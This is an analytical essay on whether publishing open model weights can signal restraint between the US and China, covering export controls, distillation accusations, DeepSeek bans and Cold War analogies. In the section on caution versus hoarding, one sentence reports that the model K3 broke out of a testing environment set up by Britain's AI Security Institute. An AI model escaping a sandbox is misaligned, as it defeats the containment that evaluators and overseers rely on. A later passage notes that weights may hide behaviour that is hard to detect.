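The Trump administration then began to encourage open models. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for them and presented them as a way to spread American standards, but it let developers decide whether to publish. So when Meta published an open version of Muse Spark in October 2026, Beijing could learn something about Meta, but very little about whether Washington would allow the release of a decisive system.

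The US government has shown that it can restrict access to closed models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and later lifted the restrictions, according to an Associated Press report in Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. 深圳市商务发展促进中心, a trade-promotion body of the Shenzhen city government, listed the ban for Chinese exporters on 22 June in its *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), and two weeks later listed the withdrawal of what it called an export-control order.

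The US government made this decision itself, so it can be attributed to the state. Washington's aim is less clear. It withdrew the order within weeks, which suggests that it was responding to a particular worry more than following a settled plan to keep AI from the rest of the world. But the order excluded people by nationality, including citizens of allied countries, which is hard to explain by a fear of criminals alone.

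### Caution or hoarding

New limits on releasing or using models may be ordinary caution about dangerous capabilities, or they may be the start of hoarding, in which a state keeps its best AI from rivals to gain an advantage. There is some evidence for both readings in Announcement No. 48.

The Commerce Ministry presents the draft as a precaution. Global Times reported that its spokesperson warned that "non-state actors or malicious entities" could get hold of AI that writes malicious code. Both the outright ban on exporting such technology and the choice to help other open-source releases go ahead fit this concern. Chinese officials also had recent reasons to worry. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that, during testing, K3 broke out of an environment set up by Britain's AI Security Institute, though it did not try to breach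 other companies' websites. In early November, China's main economic planning agency said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers.

But caution doesn't explain the thresholds for large models very well. A model can have two trillion parameters or lead the world in training efficiency without being especially dangerous, while a much smaller one might be very good at hacking. Size and rank are better measures of what a competitor would like to copy. ChinaTalk classes the controls on frontier models as mainly protecting intellectual property. It describes the catalogue's recent use as "a toolbox of weaponizable dependencies", with rare-earth processing technology as an example. In 2020 Beijing added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business.

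Chinese commentators have given this explanation openly. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade professor in Beijing, who says that updating the catalogue can stop foreigners from "cherry-picking" advanced Chinese technologies. He was discussing the whole catalogue, not AI models in particular. The ministry also promises easier exports to members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July for training, shared technology and joint rules. Favouring members of a Chinese-led organisation looks more like alliance-building than a safety measure, although a careful government might also prefer recipients it knows.

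Protecting trade secrets is still very different from seeking a monopoly on decisive AI. Many governments protect advanced industries, and Beijing may want leverage in the next trade dispute more than lasting domination. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not cutting off the supply of models now but is making clear that it can. If she is right, the draft gives Beijing an option it could later use for safety, bargaining or hoarding.

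### Evidence that would separate the two

Beijing's motive would be easier to infer from the models it blocks than from the text of the rule. Blocking a model with exceptional hacking ability would be consistent with either caution or hoarding. A more useful test would be a world-leading model whose developer had removed the dangerous abilities, with outside testers confirming the result. A cautious government should allow its release, while one hoarding AI capability would still object because the model would help rivals catch up in science, industry and AI research.

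Refusals would also look suspicious if they prevented little harm. Suppose an American company has already published a model just as good at hacking and biology as a new Chinese one. Criminals would gain little from the Chinese model, so a refusal to release it would more likely be meant to protect Chinese know-how. If the Chinese model were the first with such abilities, a refusal could be ordinary caution.

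Washington could also watch how models are distributed inside China, since an export rule does not stop a developer from giving the weights privately to Chinese companies. If Beijing considered a model too dangerous for strangers to possess, it should also limit domestic copies and require security wherever they are held. Allowing free distribution at home while banning export would suggest hoarding. However, a government that feared foreign hackers more than domestic ones might do the same, so this would be weaker evidence than a refusal to allow the export of a model that outsiders had found safe.

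Limits on release are easier to read as caution when the government says what would end them. Beijing could say, for example, that it will allow publication once developers have warned the makers of vulnerable software and given them six months to repair it. If it kept extending the delay after the repairs, safety would be a less convincing reason. Likewise, the withdrawal of the June order in the United States would be more reassuring if Washington had explained what danger had passed.

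All of this depends on outsiders knowing that a government was involved. Officials can discourage a release with a phone call, and the company can then cite business reasons. Webster suggested in July that observers watch for closed flagship models from developers that used to publish their best models. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max fits that description, but commercial motives could easily explain it too. A closed flagship from Moonshot or DeepSeek, which have more to gain from publishing, would be a stronger sign of pressure from Beijing.

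## How rival governments have responded to offers to share

American officials have had almost two years to react to the models that Moonshot and DeepSeek keep publishing, and have called them a competitive challenge, stolen property and a danger to government data. No American official appears to have said publicly that a release made a Chinese monopoly look less likely, and no Chinese official seems to have said the equivalent about Meta's releases.

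Some officials may have been reassured without saying so publicly. An American official who announced that China looked less threatening would invite attacks from Congress and weaken the case for spending on AI. But the public record does show what each government complained about, considered doing and did.

### From R1 to the first bans

After DeepSeek's R1 shook the stock market in January 2025, Donald Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry, though he also welcomed the prospect of cheaper AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, told Fox News there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on outputs from OpenAI's models. In April, a House committee on competition with China accused DeepSeek of spying, stealing and evading export controls.

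The Pentagon's network agency began blocking DeepSeek on 28 January, and the Navy, NASA and the Commerce Department also barred it from government devices (NDTV Profit, *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*). Three South Korean ministries followed in February over concerns about data collection and leaks (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

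These concerns apply mainly to DeepSeek's app, which sends what people type to servers in China. An agency can run the published weights on its own machines without sending anything abroad. Officials would probably have blocked a closed Chinese chatbot too, so the early bans are weak evidence of what they thought of the open release.

### Moonshot and the charge of copying

On 22 July 2026, six days after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company of building K3 by training it on answers from Anthropic's Fable, a practice known as distillation. He said Moonshot had switched between several ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, according to The Straits Times' *White House accuses China’s Moonshot of stealing Anthropic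 AI*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already threatened sanctions. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he said (quoted in Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded" and told the Americans to stop smearing China's achievements, according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*.

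If the charge is true, the release of K3 is a much weaker signal, because Moonshot gave away abilities that came partly from an American company. Publishing them might hurt Anthropic more than it hurt China. An official who believed Kratsios could see K3 as an attack on American business, even if Beijing meant it as a gesture of goodwill.

Kratsios did not publish his evidence. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers objected to this and pointed to K3's own technical innovations. Hamit mentions another reason for doubt, that Fable came out only shortly before K3. The American order of June 2026 also took Fable offline for 18 days of that period. However, Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models. Anthropic had previously accused it of using fraudulent accounts to generate more than 3.4 million exchanges with them.

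In September the US government widened the charge to six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so this would be a small share, though well-chosen examples of reasoning can matter more than their volume suggests.

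The remark about government awareness bears on the attribution problem. An American official may hesitate to credit Beijing with a company's generosity, but the three agencies were less hesitant to link Beijing to the companies' alleged theft. If a government holds its rival responsible for a company's offences but not for the company's concessions, the company will find it hard to reassure that government.

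### The ban that Washington considered

K3 also revived an argument inside the Trump administration over whether Americans should be able to use Chinese models at all. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that some officials had previously tried to impose de facto bans. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have cut off American users who lacked a licence. The White House had discussed letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs blocking US access to Chinese AI models* adds that officials dropped the earlier plans because they feared slowing American innovation, but that some advocates of light regulation had since left.

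Sacks, who had accused DeepSeek of copying in 2025, now warned that the big closed developers wanted the government to remove their competitors. In *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, published on 24 July, Microsoft and other companies opposed "premature restrictions" on open models and asked policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft. The statement had 25 signatories at first, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August.

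Shepard (2026) noted in Fortune that the signatories did not mention China or Moonshot, and that wider use of open models would also sell more of Nvidia's chips. Companies that wanted to keep Chinese weights available could have argued that the releases made China less threatening. They appealed to American competitiveness instead, presumably because they knew which arguments would work in Washington.

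Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the US administration "seems certain" to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. Within weeks the administration had backed off, according to a New York Times account relayed in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The White House chief of staff and the treasury and commerce secretaries had debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with the Chinese developers. After Silicon Valley protested, they turned to making American models more competitive. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, described the dispute as mostly about money and market power.

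Diplomacy probably also played a part. Industry officials told the newspaper that they expected no hard measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September. The Commerce Department had been cautious even before K3. According to a Reuters report carried by the Miami Herald in June, the department had published no additions to the Entity List since the previous October.

An internal White House framework then stated that it did not restrict open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). Limits on the use of Chinese models were still being negotiated separately. Washington left the Chinese weights available, but lobbying and an approaching summit are enough to explain that decision, so it need not reflect new trust in Beijing.

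### DeepSeek leaves the federal civilian systems

The Department of Homeland Security signed an order against DeepSeek on 24 July, the same day as the industry statement, but did not make it public until 19 October. The order required civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, starting immediately, though they could ask for exceptions within 60 days. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models.

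Most of the reasons DHS gave were about DeepSeek's own service. The company stores user data in China, where the law gives the state wide access, and questions typed by American officials could produce useful intelligence. DHS also warned that the models themselves might contain malware or other weaknesses, but the research it cited was about DeepSeek's iPhone app.

The order also covers a tool that an American contractor builds on DeepSeek's weights and runs in Virginia, even though such a tool may send no data to China. Officials may have included these tools because nobody can fully check a model's weights for hidden behaviour, or because it was simpler to exclude everything connected to DeepSeek. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence gave no reasons in their parallel orders, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek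 AI* (2026).

The order does not apply to private companies or citizens, and it doesn't stop government experts from studying the weights. While civilian agencies were deleting the model, American companies were buying access to another Chinese open model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Amazon's cloud service made GLM-5.3 generally available to its customers in the same month the order became public, according to Global Times (2026).

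The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* places the order among other measures against Chinese technology, including an import ban on new models of Chinese drones and consumer routers, neither of which involves published weights. The order does not show that the US objects to open release, since DeepSeek might have met the same treatment with a closed model.

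For similar reasons, none of these American reactions isolates the effect of publishing weights. Kratsios's accusation concerned how Moonshot had built K3, and he made it when the model was already available as a service but the company had only promised the weights. Officials were reacting to a surprisingly capable model, a low price, an alleged theft and a planned release all together. Isolating the effect of the planned release would require a comparison with the reaction to a closed Chinese model that was equally capable and equally suspect.

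### Llama, the Chinese army and closed American models

Chinese researchers treated Meta's open models as useful. In late 2024, Reuters reported that people linked to the People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama for military purposes. The report concerned a research paper, co-written by members of the army's Academy of Military Science, about an intelligence tool called ChatBIT. The Diplomat wrote that the army had begun to deploy a version of the model, but a research paper is weak evidence that soldiers were using the tool.

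A few days after Meta objected that Chinese military use of Llama broke its licence, the company announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use the model. Both countries' armed forces could then build on the same weights, but neither government seems to have concluded that the other's intentions had improved.

The Diplomat's article inferred that China saw itself as far behind, since its military researchers had chosen an American model over Chinese ones. That is a reasonable guess, though a few researchers may just have picked the tool they knew best. Either way, a military that uses a rival's openly released model has shown only that it finds the model useful. It may fear the rival as much as before, or more, because the model suggests how good the rival's unreleased ones must be.

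Closed American models have provoked more public comment from China. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* recounts that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 13 June 2026, the day after the American order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". The release must have been in preparation before the order, but the founder made good use of the contrast. He was promoting a commercial product and did not speak for the Chinese government.

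A month later, Chinese analysts saw the reported American plan to ban K3 as a sign of anxiety that America's "technological monopoly" was under challenge, according to *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper Global Times. This comes close to the fear of domination, but the analysts meant commercial and technological dominance more than a threat to China's survival. State media also have reasons to present the United States as a monopolist and China as generous, so the article is better evidence of the message Beijing wants to spread than of what its leaders believe.

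### Countries that depend on other people's models

Woodward and Rogoyski call the United States and China "producer states" and all other countries, to varying degrees, "dependent states". A dependent state is unlikely to lead in AI and usually has no plan to fight whoever does. Its ministries want to know whether they will be able to use a good model next year, at what price and on whose terms.

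The June order made that worry concrete. Open weights offer some protection against another cut-off, but Woodward and Rogoyski warn that such weights are more politically exposed than people assume. Beijing could stop the supply of new models. Washington could penalise the Chinese developer, and a bank in an allied country might then decide it had to stop using weights it already held.

Outsiders read the configuration files of Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0 and identified it as a version of DeepSeek V3. Homeland Security Newswire mentions another publicly funded model, from the Japanese developer Abeja, that uses Alibaba's Qwen. Japan's government funded both projects to build up national AI, though it relies on the United States for defence and competes with China in many other areas. Using Chinese models doesn't mean Japan trusts Beijing, because a programme with a limited budget can get further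 by adapting a strong Chinese model than by training a weaker one from scratch.

South Korea shows that a government can be suspicious of Chinese models and still leave room for them. Its ministries were worried about leaks, which they could address by controlling where their data went. No change to their own computers would have relieved a fear of Chinese domination.

Countries adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, good and hard to take away, so their spread abroad is poor evidence that they reassure a rival. The US government, by contrast, already has better models and fears what China might do with one that surpassed them.

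### Atoms for Peace

The United States has twice offered to share a technology that its main rival feared, and historians can now compare both sides' public statements with some of their private writing. On 8 December 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed to the United Nations General Assembly that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other fissile material to a new international agency, which would guard it and allocate it to peaceful uses such as medicine, farming and electricity. He specifically invited the Soviet Union, which had tested its first atomic bomb four years earlier.

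Eisenhower kept the weapons, the designs and the factories. In his 1953 Atoms for Peace speech, he said the American stockpile far exceeded all the explosive power used in the Second World War. The stockpile grew from about 1,200 warheads in 1953 to more than 18,000 in 1960.

The Soviet government answered on 21 December that it was willing to talk, but objected that the plan would put only a small part of the world's atomic material to peaceful use and leave most of it for bombs. It wanted a pledge not to use nuclear weapons at all. In a note of April 1954 it added that peaceful reactors would produce material that could be used in weapons.

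Eisenhower's diary shows that the Soviet suspicion had some basis. Two days after the speech, he wrote that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviets and still improve its relative position in the Cold War. In the terms used earlier for model releases, the offer required too little sacrifice to distinguish a restrained state from an ambitious one. Eisenhower may also have sincerely wanted to reduce the danger, and the diary entry is consistent with both readings.

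The Soviet Union eventually joined the United States in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which opened in 1957 but never became the large bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described. The United States offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, and the Soviet Union offered 50. Most nuclear aid went directly from one country to another instead of through the agency, and the arms race continued.

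Sharing nuclear technology also spread the means to make weapons. At a 1955 conference in Geneva, scientists from the leading countries published much that had been secret, including methods of extracting plutonium from used fuel. Canada gave India a research reactor, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

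Atoms for Peace helped some countries move faster toward nuclear weapons and did little to calm the Soviet Union, the rival it was addressed to. But France built its own bomb, China had early Soviet help, and Israel got its main reactor from France. India might have managed without the program, since its scientists were capable and its rivalry with China gave it a strong motive. The program's most lasting contribution was the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency. After 1970 they checked civilian nuclear material in most of the world under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which reassured many governments about their neighbours.

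### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme to find ways of shooting down nuclear missiles. Within a week he told reporters that a future president could offer the same defence to the Soviet Union. Moscow feared SDI because a country with a working shield could strike first and then stop whatever missiles its victim had left.

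Reagan put the idea more formally in a letter to Mikhail Gorbachev on 25 July 1986. Under his proposal, after several years of research, a side that wanted to deploy defences would have to present a plan for sharing their benefits and eliminating ballistic missiles. If two years of talks brought no agreement, that side could deploy after giving six months' notice. The United States could therefore have deployed alone if the Soviets rejected its plan. Nobody had yet built the shield, so there was nothing to share in the meantime.

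At their summit in Reykjavik that October, Reagan repeated the promise and Gorbachev told him he could not take it seriously. According to the American record of the meeting, Gorbachev said the United States would not share even oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery, and that sharing SDI would be "a second American revolution". The two men came close to agreeing to give up most of their nuclear weapons, but Gorbachev wanted research confined to laboratories for ten years, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

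Gorbachev was testing the large promise against smaller ones that the Americans could have kept much more easily. Chinese officials can apply the same test to American open models, since a government that gives away weights while tightening controls on the chips needed to run them looks less generous than one that shares both. American officials can compare K3 with Beijing's restrictions on rare-earth exports.

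The superpowers later made progress by another route. Gorbachev stopped insisting that a treaty on medium-range missiles wait for a deal on SDI, and he and Reagan signed one in December 1987. Each country destroyed missiles while the other's inspectors watched. The United States never shared a shield because it never built the one Reagan had described. In 1992 George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin discussed a joint defence system, but it was never built either. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed. Yeltsin no longer saw Washington as the enemy, and an offer that Gorbachev had dismissed sounded plausible to him. In this case, trust seems to have come first and made the offer credible.

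### How weights differ from uranium and missile shields

Gorbachev's main objection to Reagan's offer does not apply to Moonshot's K3. Reagan promised to share something in the future, but K3 is already on other people's computers, and a sceptic in Washington can run it. A promise to publish a decisive system that does not yet exist is much more like Reagan's offer and deserves much of the same doubt.

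The nuclear comparison also fails in other ways. A country that gives away uranium has less of it, while a developer that publishes weights keeps its own copy and loses only exclusive use of the model. Eisenhower's agency would have chosen who received material, weighed it and sent inspectors to check that it was still there. When India misused a reactor, the supplier and the terms of supply were known. Published weights have no list of recipients, and inspectors can't count the copies. The safeguards that eventually made nuclear sharing tolerable have no obvious equivalent for a model that anyone can download.

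Uranium also needs years of further work before it becomes a weapon, in large buildings that satellites can see. A model that is good at hacking is ready to use, and the main obstacle is getting the hardware to run it. But models become outdated quickly. Plutonium from the 1960s still works in a bomb, while few governments would fear a rival whose best model was Llama from 2023.

Eisenhower and Reagan made their offers to another government as heads of government, while Moonshot released K3 to the public for its own reasons. In both older cases, the rival responded to an official offer by looking first at what the other side had kept. A rival might react differently to a commercial release that wasn't addressed to it. Two cases from one country, both during the Cold War, are also too few to support a general rule.

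### Testing how officials read a release

No published survey or experiment appears to have examined what officials or citizens infer from a rival's open release. The closest studies are experiments by Quek and by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, which concerned threats of force. Download figures and opinion polls about Chinese technology don't measure this, because people can like a model and still distrust the state it comes from.

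A better experiment would ask people to read about a company in a rival country that has built a powerful AI model. Versions of the story would differ in whether the company publishes the weights or keeps them and sells access, and in whether the model is slightly behind the best available or clearly ahead. Everything else, including the price and the model's hacking ability, would stay the same. Participants would estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, how likely it is that the rival state wants sole control of decisive AI. They would also choose between policies, such as tightening chip exports or opening talks.

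If the costly-signal argument is right, publishing the trailing model should barely change the estimates, while publishing the leading one should lower them considerably. If both lower them equally, people are responding to the gesture rather than to how much was given up. If neither does, open release is a poor way to reassure anyone. Other versions could vary whether the government ordered the release, permitted it or had no say, and whether it faced a credible accusation of copying.

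Surveying the public would be feasible. Researchers would need about 3,100 people, or about 780 in each of the four basic groups, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that publication matters 5 points more for the leading model than for the trailing one. This assumes that answers typically vary by about 25 points from person to person. Officials are harder to recruit, and with 50 in each group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. It would also have to run in both countries, and Chinese officials might not feel free to answer honestly.

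Questions about imaginary countries may produce clearer answers than questions about real ones, because someone who has worked on China policy for ten years has firm beliefs that a paragraph about Country X doesn't affect. Researchers could therefore also question the same group of American and Chinese specialists every month, in confidence, about the other state's aims and about events that they can check later, such as whether Beijing will let a company publish a model that leads the world. In late 2026 such a panel would have answered before and after Moonshot published K3.1 Pro, and again after Alibaba withheld Qwen4-Max two weeks later.
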